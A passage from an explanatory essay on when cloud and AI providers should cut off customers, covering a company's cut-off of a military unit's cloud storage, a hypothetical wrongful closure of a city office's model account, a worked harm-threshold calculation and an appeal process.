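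Orders can also be reconsidered or overturned. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that a year later it was rethinking the ban it had imposed with the fine. An authority that skips a step to save time may have its whole decision overturned in court.

### When the customer goes elsewhere

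Microsoft's final report cited press accounts that the Israeli ministry planned to move the data to a rival cloud. Globes reported that by May 2026 the military's computing units had moved a large part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. It also reported that people in the industry believe those companies' contracts with Israel make it hard for them to cancel on their own initiative. If so, the cut-off sent the data to suppliers with less power to stop misuse.

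Berger worries that if one company can cut off a security agency on its own, perhaps without notice, governments may stop relying on private suppliers. It is also unclear why a company that refuses to store intercepted calls should keep selling the same unit a spreadsheet program. Berger suggests that lawmakers consider whether governments should have a say in such decisions, but the government is often the customer. Berger doubts that courts or the security services' own watchdogs can be relied on to restrain surveillance in wartime, which leaves the supplier as one of the few parties able to refuse.

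Even if the customer moves elsewhere, a refusal can cost it money, delay it and put the dispute on the public record. The effect depends on the program's scale, since few companies can store 11,500 terabytes, while Veldmar's program would run on a downloaded model the same week. An order from an authority binds the city whichever model it uses, so the city can't escape it by switching models.

### Cutting off an honest office

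Now suppose the provider has made a mistake. The neighbouring city, which ranks families by working hours as its law requires, also asks a model for grades from A to E. In April the provider's staff see 600 named households with a grade for each, read this as social scoring and close the account. The office loses its ranking program and the tool it uses to answer parents' questions and translate letters for those who don't speak the local language. It sends its decisions a month late, so some of the 600 families can't tell an employer when they can start work, and they don't know that an AI company was involved.

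A provider can estimate how sure it should be before it acts. Suppose closing a real scheme saves 90 families from losing a place, and closing an honest account delays 600 families by a month. If a month's wait counts as one unit of harm and losing a place counts as ten, the first prevents 900 units and the second causes 600. Closing the account then does more good than harm only if the chance that the scheme is real is above 600 / (600 + 900), or 40%. If the provider blocks only the grading program, three clerks could rank the families by hand in about a week, and the harm of acting against an honest account falls to 150 units.

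| Response | Chance of a real scheme needed | The same, if half of the real schemes move to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account | 40% | 57% |
| Block only the grading program | 14% | 25% |

The weights are invented, but they show why the size of the response matters as much as the quality of the evidence. In the example of the provider with 500,000 customers, 22% of the accounts remaining after two checks were real schemes. Closing those accounts without asking any questions would do more harm than good. Blocking the grading program might be justified, but only if most schemes did not move elsewhere. A letter costs a stamp and takes ten days, and an honest answer can bring the estimated chance that an account is a real scheme close to 0% or 100%.

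The provider will sometimes be wrong, so the customer needs a quick way to appeal. The provider should tell the city which clause it applied and which program caused the problem, without revealing who reported it. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal within a couple of working days. If families are waiting, the provider should restore everything except the disputed program in the meantime. The neighbouring city could win its appeal by sending the page of law that requires it to rank families by working hours. If an appeal succeeds, the provider also has to correct anything it told an authority or another company about the account. Otherwise the customer may still fail the next supplier's customer check.
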